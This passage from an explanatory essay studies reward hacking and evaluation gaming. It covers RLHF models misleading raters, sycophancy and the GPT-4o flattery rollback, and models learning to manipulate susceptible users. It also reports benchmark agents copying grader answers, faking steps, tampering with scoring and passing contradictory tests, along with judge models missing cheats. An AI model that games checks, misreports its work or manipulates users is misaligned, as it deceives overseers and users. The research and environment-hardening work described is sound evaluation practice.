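Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

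Chandna and colleagues changed several things at once, so they also ran the new model and prompts with the old restrictions on the story. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But even with the restrictions back, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts must have prevented the fall, so Chandna and colleagues go too far when they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text.

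Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall. A model whose accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments became more persuasive would not meet this definition, even though it would mislead raters in the way Wen and colleagues described. Testing whether the repaired model was more misleading would require human raters, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study.

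Chandna and colleagues did not repair the task-specific version, though its reward model also lacked the story, and they did not retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

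The original authors replied that flawed rewards were part of the design, meant to imitate weak supervision, and that they had neither told the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They argued that hiding the story from the reward model was realistic because real raters cannot check a long article in a few minutes. They added that many companies also shorten long texts because they cannot afford to train on them, and that whether a flaw counts as intentional is a matter of degree.

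The reply is fair about intention but less convincing about realism. A rater with three minutes can at least look up a quotation, as the raters in the experiment could, but the reward model had nothing to look it up in. The reward model's training data came from an earlier study whose judges had not seen the full story either, but they had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. A developer who found they had cut a story to a tenth of its length and then asked about all of it would probably treat this as a bug. The paper also does not mention the cuts.

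The human results are still valid measurements. Experienced people with a few minutes and some money at stake approved many more wrong outputs after the model's training than before. In the reading task, however, the model mostly could not see the evidence, and the reward could not check answers against it. The results therefore don't show that RLHF has this effect when the model and the reward both have the information they need, and the repaired run suggests that a model may then learn to answer correctly. The programming result is better supported, because most of the problems were intact and the narrow reward was close to what the raters did. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

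The models in the experiment had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the human study with a current model. A stronger model might bluff less because it could answer more questions honestly, but it might also argue better for a wrong answer. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that many studies of human-like misbehavior in AI need better evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

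### Agreement and feedback from users

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the rater, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. This requires no invented evidence, and it works best on people who are confident and mistaken. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that five AI assistants adjusted their answers to fit the opinions users expressed. When people compared pairs of responses, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response they preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

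This work shows that the preference exists in the data reward models learn from. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training misleads people because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the model in its human study was told to deceive.

Paid raters are asked to judge an answer, but users who click a thumbs-up in a chat program are saying whether they liked it, and they may like being told that they are right. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good behavior. The simulated users were also language models,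 so the experiment shows what training can teach a model but not how many real people would reward manipulation.

OpenAI had a version of this problem with ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company said in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

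Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The user trial could not serve as an audit measure, because it measured the same kind of approval, from the same kind of people, that the training had rewarded.

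The GPT-4o case is better evidence than the reading experiment that the problem occurs in practice, because OpenAI was trying to improve a product, not study deception. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and the explanation comes from the company itself. The fault was easy to see once millions of people used the model, whereas a subtle error in a long program might go unnoticed for much longer.

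### Why false positives matter more after optimization

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It can answer 60 correctly, but any answer it writes to the other 40 will be wrong. Raters approve 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. If the model answers each question once, raters approve 54 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, so about 7 percent of approved answers are wrong.

The model could instead try each question up to 20 times and keep the first answer that a rater approves. If each attempt has the same independent chance of approval, correct answers to all 60 questions it can answer will almost certainly pass. The chance that raters reject 20 wrong answers in a row is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, so a wrong answer passes on 88 percent of the 40 questions it can't answer, or about 35. Total approval rises from 58 to 95, although the model can still answer only 60 questions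 correctly, and 37 percent of the approved answers are now wrong.

| False positive rate for a single answer | Wrong answers approved with one attempt | Wrong answers approved with up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 35.1 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 25.7 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 7.3 |

Repeated attempts make a rater's wrong rejections less harmful, because the model can try again, but they make wrong approvals a bigger problem, because the first one ends the search. Halving the false positive rate from 10 to 5 percent halves wrong approvals when the model has one attempt, but reduces them by only about a quarter when it has 20.

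If the first rater accepted the 35 wrong answers only through carelessness, a second rater would reject about 90 percent of them. The second rater would reject few of them if the answers contain something that most people find convincing, such as an invented statistic. Training can also teach a model to include the convincing feature at the first attempt, and the false positive rate measured before training then no longer applies. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the raters had taken no part in the training, so the model could not have learned to exploit their individual lapses and must have learned something that worked on people in general.

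The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, can rise without a model becoming more dangerous to rely on. Suppose that before training a model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and raters approve 20 of those, a rate of 40 percent. After training it gets only 20 wrong and raters approve 14, a rate of 70 percent. Fewer wrong answers get through, and the rate may have risen only because the model stopped making obvious mistakes. Wen and colleagues avoided this confusion by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A developer needs both that rate and the total number of wrong answers approved. Both require tasks whose answers someone has already established by slower means.

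## Measuring exploitation as tasks get harder

An AI agent may cheat more on a long project than on a short exercise because the project takes more work, because its additional files and tools create more loopholes, or both. To separate these causes, researchers make the task harder to complete honestly, leave the available shortcuts unchanged, and compare the same agents' exploit rates on both versions. The evaluator has to detect cheating equally well in both versions, or a difference in exploit rates could come from the detection.

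Controlled comparisons are easier to arrange with AI agents than with schools or hospitals, because a researcher can copy a task exactly and change one feature of it.

### When a shortcut is worth taking

A common explanation for cheating on hard tasks is that agents take a shortcut when it is worth more to them than honest work. That comparison has to include the risk that honest work fails and the risk that the shortcut is detected. In an example with invented numbers, success is worth 10 points to the agent. The shortcut takes 1 point of effort however hard the task is, and if the evaluator detects it, the agent loses 10 points instead of gaining 10. The shortcut is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5 points if the chance of detection is 20 percent, and −1 point if it is 50 percent.

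| Task | Chance of honest success | Effort of honest work | Value of honest work | Value of shortcut, 20% detection | Value of shortcut, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 1 | 8.5 | 5 | −1 |
| Moderate | 75% | 2 | 5.5 | 5 | −1 |
| Hard | 50% | 4 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Impossible | 0% | 4 | −4 | 5 | −1 |

With 20 percent detection, honest work scores higher than the shortcut on the easy and moderate tasks, but the shortcut scores higher on the hard one, even though the shortcut is the same on every task. With 50 percent detection, honest work scores higher on the hard task too. Both choices then lose points on the impossible task, so the agent does best to give up if the evaluation allows it.

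A language model usually receives no reward during an evaluation, because its training is already over. The example therefore describes what training would tend to strengthen, and a model need not make this calculation during a run. Researchers can still test the example's predictions that exploitation should rise when honest work gets harder, fall when the shortcut gets harder, and be very common when honest success is impossible and detection is unlikely.

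### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on realistic computer work that an agent could complete without cheating. The four families of tasks, each with six steps, were processing data and training a small model on it, searching logs for the cause of a fault, making a program faster, and rebuilding a damaged dataset. The agents could run commands and Python programs but had no internet access, and they had 15 minutes per task. A grader that the agent couldn't access recomputed the answers, and a separate rule-based check searched the record of commands and file accesses for exploits. A run could therefore count as both correct and exploitative.

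The rules sorted exploits into six categories:

- *leakage*: taking the answer from nearby information that is not part of the task
- *tampering*: changing the code or settings that measure the result
- *sequence manipulation*: skipping a required step, often by faking its output
- *proxy gaming*: satisfying a shallow check, such as a required file format, with little or no real content
- *special-casing*: writing a solution that works only for the visible tests
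- *denial of evaluation*: crashing or stalling the grader to avoid a bad score

In one log task, an agent had to find identifiers in a 50-megabyte file. Doing this honestly took about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers from it, using two commands. Sequence manipulation was the most common category of exploit, at 31 percent.

Thaman made a standard and a hard variant of each step. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including these:

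| Model | Standard variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone could be chance, so Thaman relies on the pattern across models. If difficulty had no effect and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all 13 rising would be 1 in 8,192. That figure overstates the evidence because all the models faced the same kinds of task. One hard variant with a shortcut that models were unusually likely to take could have raised every model's rate.

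Thaman states that the hard variants offered the same shortcuts as the standard ones. But the hard variants also had 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, stricter output formats, more hidden checks and more decoys. A tighter time limit makes honest success harder, so it doesn't undermine the general result, but it leaves open whether agents would cheat more on a long project with a generous deadline. The decoys are a bigger problem because Thaman's rules for restricting file access list them, alongside cached answers, as information that an agent might misuse. Adding decoys may therefore have added apparent shortcuts.

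The samples were also small, because each run cost $5 to $50. Each model attempted ten instances of each family, or 60 steps, plus 35 chains of linked steps across all four families. A single exploit would be more than 1 percent of a family's results, however one counts the chains, but Thaman reports rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3 in the separate families without explaining how they could be so low. It is safest to read the lowest rates as close to zero and ignore the differences between them.

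Thaman checked the detection rules by hand. Three of 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. Finding none in 50 is consistent with exploits in up to about 6 percent of unflagged runs, which is higher than the measured rate for most models in the table.

The paper also reports that, among models that reveal their reasoning, 72 percent of exploits came with a written justification. The main text calls its sample excerpts of this reasoning verbatim, but an appendix describes them as synthetic reconstructions of recurring patterns, so they are not direct evidence for the finding.

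All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gray Swan measured exploit rates from under 1 percent to over 60 percent in newer models. The benchmark is therefore more useful for showing how difficulty affects a model's exploit rate than for the rate itself.

### Steps the agent cannot check

In some runs, an agent had to complete a chain of up to seven steps, each using the results of the one before. Exploit rates were low in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately at three and four steps, jumped at five, and then leveled off or fell slightly.

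Thaman attributes the jump to agents being unable to check their own work at the fifth step. In all four families, an agent can check its results in the first four steps, for example by counting records, but the grader judges the fifth with data or limits that the agent cannot see, such as hidden test cases. An agent that has worked honestly then cannot tell whether it has succeeded, so honest work looks less reliable.

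The leveling off at six and seven steps fits this explanation better than one based on length alone. However, each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average exploit rate at length five was 8.1 percent, or about five of the 65 chains that 13 models would have attempted. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by moving the hidden check to the second step, or by building a five-step chain without one.

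The result also fits poorly with the idea that agents are good at judging whether fabricating is worthwhile. A grader that recomputes results on hidden data is more likely to reject a fabricated result, so a well-informed agent would have less reason to fabricate at that step. The agents may not have known how the grader worked, or their training may have taught them to produce something plausible whenever they were unsure.

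### Two models with the same origin

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as the same pretrained model. Their developer then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman measured exploit rates of 0.6 percent for V3 (95 percent range, 0.1 to 2.6) and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero (10.0 to 18.5). The gap was 12 to 15 percentage points in every task family.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it has two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit, or the example answers may have taught V3 not to. Thaman treats the comparison as observational because everything after pretraining differed. The two Claude 4.5 models were also trained with reinforcement learning but had no exploits on the standard variants, so reinforcement learning does not always lead to a high exploit rate.

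Harder tasks made a difference of 3.3 points for DeepSeek V3 and 8.4 for R1-Zero, both smaller than the gap between the two models. For someone choosing a model for difficult work, the model's training may matter more than the difficulty of the work.

### Games with planted shortcuts

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the shortcuts themselves, which kept them fixed more strictly. They gave AI agents text-based games and access to a simulated file system. A file in that system contained the solution, and the game's source code, which the agents could read, contained a bug. The software recorded every use of either shortcut, so nobody had to judge afterward whether an agent had cheated.

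The difficulty experiment used three games. In Wordle, the player guesses a five-letter word. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles back into order. Each game had five levels:

| Level | Wordle: guesses allowed | Tower of Hanoi: disks | Fewest legal moves | Fewest moves with the bug | 15-puzzle: random moves used to shuffle |
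|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 63 | 11 | 35 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 127 | 13 | 50 |

The two columns of moves follow from the rules of the Tower of Hanoi. With n disks, an honest player needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, so the player can move every disk but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and then move the others on top of it. This takes 2n − 1 moves, which is 2 fewer than an honest player needs with three disks and 114 fewer with seven.

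Five models played each game ten times at each level, for a total of 750 plays. The rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Ten plays are too few to measure the rate well for any one combination of model, game and level. If a model hacked in five of the ten, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points, so the general rise is much better supported than any single model's curve.

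Part of the rise in exploitation could be accidental. A harder Tower of Hanoi takes more moves, which gives a confused player more chances to place a disk illegally. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model might trigger a bug by mistake. Wordle largely avoids this problem, since harder versions allow fewer guesses. In a two-guess game, one model read in the source code that the game filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It called this a cheat mechanism and planned to use it, then also opened the answer file.

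Opening a file is less clearly cheating. The agents had permission to use the file system, and the basic instructions did not rule out any file. When the instructions explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behavior, all the models hacked less but did not stop. Unclear rules may therefore explain some of the original hacking, but they do not explain all of it.

### Pressure, hiding places and repetition

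Roth and colleagues also varied the stakes. In some prompts they only asked the agent to win, in others they promised rewards and punishments, and in the most extreme they told the agent it would be replaced if it lost. Raising the stakes made little difference to how much the agents hacked, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under greater pressure.

This is not necessarily evidence against the cost explanation, because higher stakes could push agents in either direction. In the worked example with 20 percent detection, doubling both the reward and the penalty increases the shortcut's lead on the hard task from 4 points to 5, but it also increases honest work's lead on the moderate task from 0.5 points to 2. A threat in a prompt also doesn't change any actual reward, and the models may have ignored it or taken it as a sign that they were being tested.

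Making the shortcut harder to reach had a clearer effect. In another Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues made a solution file the only shortcut and set six levels of difficulty for reaching it. They ran each model 30 times at each level. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted in a crowded set of folders. Hacking fell steadily as the difficulty rose. Two models used the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at the others.

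The cost explanation predicts these results, but an agent that never found the file could not have chosen to reject the shortcut. Recording whether each agent found the file would show how many found it and did not use it.

A third experiment tested whether agents repeat a hack they have already used. Three models played sequences of ten Wordle games and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this behavior "addictive". A simpler explanation is that an agent that remembers the file's location doesn't have to search for it again, so the shortcut takes less effort. The models that hacked once may also have been more inclined to hack from the start. Vaid's experiments address this second possibility, because the researcher controlled which agents saw an accepted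 cheat, and the agents that saw one later cheated more on a new problem.

Ten games in one sequence are not ten independent tests, because the agent can reuse what it found in earlier games. If an agent discovers the file in game four and uses it from then on, its hacking rate for the sequence is 70 percent. If it needs four games to find the file, the same agent might hack in none of ten separate games.

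### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took difficulty to its limit with programming tasks that could not be solved honestly. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter, self-contained problems. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written specification. Some tests required a wrong result, for example 3 where the specification implied 2. Others required two different results for the same input.

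For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that both the original correct fix and an unchanged program failed the altered tests. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

When a test required a wrong result, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks with tests that contradicted each other, it cheated in 54 percent of cases. None of these tasks could be passed honestly, so the chance of honest success cannot explain the difference between the two benchmarks. The agents had more tools on the SWE-bench tasks, which may have made cheating easier, and the instructions also differed somewhat.

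On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under the loosest instructions and 1 percent under the strictest, which told it to stop when a test was wrong and not to tailor the code to that test. The loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all tests, so an agent that passed was arguably obeying one of two conflicting orders. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time under another version that omitted the order to pass the tests.

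Letting agents stop and ask for help also reduced exploitation. In the main SWE-bench experiment, agents received feedback on failed submissions and had to keep working for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's exploitation rate on contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. The change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An evaluation that accepts "this cannot be done" as an answer may therefore get fewer false successes on very hard tasks, though agents may also give up on tasks they could have solved.

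Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on tasks whose original versions were harder but found less, which seems to contradict the results from the other two benchmarks. They suggest that an agent has to understand a program before it can cheat, and a difficult bug may involve many files.

This fits the effort explanation, because the difficulty of the original task mainly affected how much work the cheating took. An honest attempt had no chance on any of the altered tasks, whether the original was easy or hard. By contrast, Thaman and Roth and colleagues tried to make honest work harder without changing the shortcut. In ordinary software, a more complicated program may make both harder, so the exploit rate could rise or fall. Exploitation also takes skill, so a low rate on these tasks may mean that a model was unwilling or unable to cheat.

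### People who just miss a goal

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether people who miss a goal are more likely to lie about their results. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make words from seven letters. One group was told to do its best. Another group had a goal of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of people in a pilot study had reached. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

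The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported on a separate sheet whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They put the two documents in different boxes and believed nobody could connect them. The researchers could match the documents without knowing who the students were, because a final round had used a different set of letters for each student.

| Group | Students who overstated at least once | Average share of missed rounds overstated | Overstated when one word short |
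|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 3% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal only | 22.7% | 8% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal and $2 a round | 30.2% | 13% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Some of these overstatements were probably honest mistakes, since a student with eight valid words might have counted an invalid ninth. But the students without a goal could have made the same mistake, and they overstated less often. The evidence is stronger for the group with money than for the group with only a goal, and the difference between those two groups could be chance.

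Some students with a goal overstated their results in some rounds and admitted a miss in others. They averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.0 in the rounds where they admitted a miss. Money and the risk of detection cannot explain this difference, because a false claim paid the same $2 after three words as after eight, and the students thought they were equally safe from detection in both cases. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people find a small lie easier to justify and a near miss harder to admit. People, then, are deterred from taking a shortcut partly by how it would make them feel about themselves, and more so the further they are from the goal.

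Schweitzer and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the goal, so their experiment is not directly comparable to the AI benchmarks. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) is a closer match. Its laboratory and field studies found that goals for results had a worse effect on honesty when they were more difficult. Goals for learning reduced unethical behavior without reducing performance.

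The students' behavior suggests that people may fall so far short of a very hard goal that few pretend to have met it, while a moderately hard goal produces many near misses. The AI benchmarks have not tested whether agents respond the same way. Researchers could do so by comparing runs in which honest work passes nine of ten tests with runs in which it passes three.

### Scoring longer tasks

The tasks in these benchmarks are fairly short, but AI agents can now do work that takes a skilled person many hours. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes about half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed this length doubling every four months, and METR has since added tasks that take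 people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

One reason is that long tasks are scarce and expensive to calibrate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, explains that METR's tests then had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the figures for how long the long tasks take humans were more often guesses. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66. With so few long tasks, one or two undetected exploits could noticeably change a model's result.

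ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. Counting the attempts in which people had failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could be about 4 or 23 hours. An experiment that compares exploit rates on "5-hour" and "10-hour" tasks may therefore not be comparing the difficulties its designers intended.

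Some long tasks also have no answer to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Such work is harder to do than a coding exercise, and harder to assess because the score depends on expert opinion.

Cheating becomes harder to detect as tasks grow more complex. Zhong and colleagues gave language models records of runs known to be cheats. The models detected 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on the short LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the judging model accepted an agent's explanation that it had broken the specification to stay compatible with older software.

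If a judging model misses more of the cheats on long tasks than on short ones, it can hide a real rise in cheating. Suppose agents cheat on 10 percent of short tasks and 15 percent of long ones, and the judging model detects 88 percent of the short cheats and 55 percent of the long ones. The evaluator would record rates of 8.8 and 8.3 percent and might conclude that longer tasks made no difference. Dividing each recorded rate by the share of cheats detected gives the true rate, provided there are no false alarms. The evaluator has to measure that share separately for short and long tasks, and can do so with impossible tasks of each length, where any pass must be a cheat. The correction will be wrong if agents cheat differently when an honest solution exists.

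## Closing a loophole and checking what happens next

Evaluators who find a shortcut can often close it, for example by moving a file of answers or bringing in an outside grader. If agents stop using that shortcut, they may have started to do the work properly, or they may have switched to another shortcut that nobody has found yet. A repair therefore needs much the same checking as a rise in scores:

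1. Before changing anything, record the score, the exploit rate and an audit measure of the true objective.
2. Close the shortcut for a randomly chosen part of the agents or tasks. Without a comparison group, other changes can look like effects of the repair.
3. Measure the true objective again in both groups.
4. Look for a new shortcut, starting with whatever the evaluation still doesn't check and the agent could use for the same purpose.
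5. Repeat the measurements once the agents have had time to adapt.

Suppose coding agents pass 80 percent of the tests they can see but only 60 percent of equally difficult hidden tests. An evaluator closes a shortcut and measures both again:

| Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | The shortcut is gone, and the agents' work is no better than before |
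| 80% | 80% | The agents replaced the shortcut with honest work |
| 80% | 60% | The agents found another shortcut, or the old one is still open |
| 50% | 50% | The repair also made honest work harder |

Even in the first row, the repair is useful because it makes the score accurate. New York's change of graders mainly had this benefit, while the audit reform in Gujarat also led plants to pollute less.

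### Certain audits in Indonesian villages

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether a guaranteed audit would reduce theft from road projects in 608 villages on Java. A national program typically gave each village about $8,800 to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. After the program awarded the money, but before building began, Olken arranged for some villages to be told that the agency would definitely audit them. He chose whole subdistricts at random, because officials in neighboring villages might otherwise have expected an audit too.

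Olken measured the theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the roads contained, and asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village reported spending. He also built several test roads without any theft, to allow for the material that builders normally lose.

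About 28 percent of reported road spending was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, and 19 percent in villages with one. Olken puts the effect at about 8 percentage points, although one version of the analysis gave only 4.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Auditing during construction rather than only afterward made no significant difference, so the threat of an audit probably mattered more than anything the auditors corrected. Aspects of quality that cost little but depend on skill, such as the shape of the rocks, did not change, so it is unlikely that the villages had simply found better builders.

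Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, mostly with paperwork. In 38 percent, officials had not followed the purchasing rules, and in 17 percent they lacked receipts. A missing receipt does not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Olken estimated that only about 6 percent of the money was missing in audited villages where the head faced reelection within two years, so officials may have worried more about losing votes than about being prosecuted.

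The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but did not check who had worked on it. When an audit was guaranteed, relatives of village government officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head became about 14 points more likely. These increases are large, since only 30 percent of all surveyed households had such work.

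Officials may have given their relatives jobs to make up for money they could no longer steal, or because they trusted them to help make sure the road would pass inspection. Olken found some evidence for the first explanation, though he does not consider it conclusive. Villagers with many social connections, whom officials might also have trusted, did not gain significantly from the audits, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Even if this was favoritism, it probably harmed the village less than missing gravel would have, because a relative who does the work still helps to build the road.

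Audits may also lead other people to leave the checking to the auditor. In some villages, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 percent and less of the wage money went missing, but the invitations did not reduce missing spending on materials, which made up most of the cost. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) built on this experiment in another paper called *Monitoring Corruption*, which found that the efforts to involve villagers greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was planned, but not where one was. Even so, Olken concluded that the audits saved more than enough money to justify their cost.

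### Ecuadorian firms that declared more revenue

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority compared companies' tax returns with what their customers, banks and others had reported about them. It then e-mailed nearly 8,000 notices about returns that seemed to understate revenue. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how the firms responded. The notices concerned past years, so firms could change what they had reported but not the business they had done.

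Between 11 and 19 percent of firms filed an amended return, depending on the year. E-mailing the notices was cheap, but some never arrived, and the authority could not prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice unless it had delivered one by hand.

Among firms that raised their declared revenue after learning the missing amount, the increase averaged 93 cents for each dollar. Firms also declared an extra 96 cents of costs for each dollar of added revenue. Because they paid tax on profit, this canceled almost the whole effect. For a firm with $100,000 of missing revenue, the averages work out as follows:

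- Declared revenue rises by $93,000.
- Declared costs rise by about $89,300.
- Declared profit rises by about $3,700. Firms had to give 15 percent of profit to employees and pay 25 percent tax on the rest, so the extra tax is about $790.

An official who tracked only the gap in revenue would have recorded a great success among these firms.

Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest mistakes were the main reason firms added both revenue and costs. A firm that had forgotten part of its business would have left out both, but 28 percent of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue at all, and the added costs most often appeared under "Other Administrative Costs", which are difficult to verify.

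Some of the added costs may still have been real. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a firm trying to avoid an audit has a reason to hide both revenue and costs, because a given profit looks more plausible for a small firm than for a large one. The tax authority could tell real costs from invented ones only through full audits, which the cross-check was supposed to make unnecessary.

The Indonesian accounts followed a similar pattern. Reported prices for sand and gravel were close to the real ones, which an auditor can easily check with a supplier. Overstated quantities accounted for all the missing money. When a reward depends on a total, an evaluator who checks one part of it should watch the parts that remain hard to check.

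### Hardening a test environment

With AI agents, the evaluator controls the whole working environment and can close several shortcuts at once. Thaman did this in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, first with each of four changes alone and then with all of them together:

| Change | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Vary file names or add a unique code to each copy of a task | 5.2% |
| Verify at each step that the agent did the required work | 4.4% |
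| Remove files that the task does not require | 4.1% |
| Protect the scoring files and reject badly formatted output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the 6.5 available, so some exploits must have been vulnerable to more than one change. But no single change came close to the combined effect of all four.

Part of this improvement was guaranteed, since an agent cannot copy answers from a folder that no longer exists. The agents' other behavior is more informative: they did not turn to other exploits that Thaman's rules could detect, and they still did the work. The success rate fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. It could have fallen by several points if most exploiting agents had been unable to succeed honestly.

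Thaman considers the changes technically straightforward, though public benchmarks rarely include them. They take some engineering work, and evaluators must ensure that stricter formats and fewer files do not hinder honest agents.

The experiment provides less evidence about how models search for new shortcuts. Thaman's detection rules cover known kinds of exploit, so an agent that used a new kind could appear honest. The models had also finished training before they encountered the hardened tasks, and further training on those tasks could reward them for exploiting any remaining loophole. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless evaluators keep improving their defenses.

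Testing again for the old shortcut is not enough, because a model that avoids one shortcut may readily use another. In the games built by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 never opened a planted solution file but exploited planted bugs in 28 percent of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro used either shortcut in at most 8 percent of trials, but in two-player games it read its opponent's private instructions in 34 percent. The games differed between shortcuts, so these rates do not show which shortcut models are most likely to take.

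An evaluator can also use an attacker to look for the next weakness. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang and colleagues' system uses a language model as the attacker and keeps a record of earlier attacks so that a new repair does not undo an old one. The system stops after several rounds without an accepted repair, which may mean that the rubric is sound or that the attacker is not good enough. Each round requires several more calls to language models.

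### Hiding part of the rubric during training

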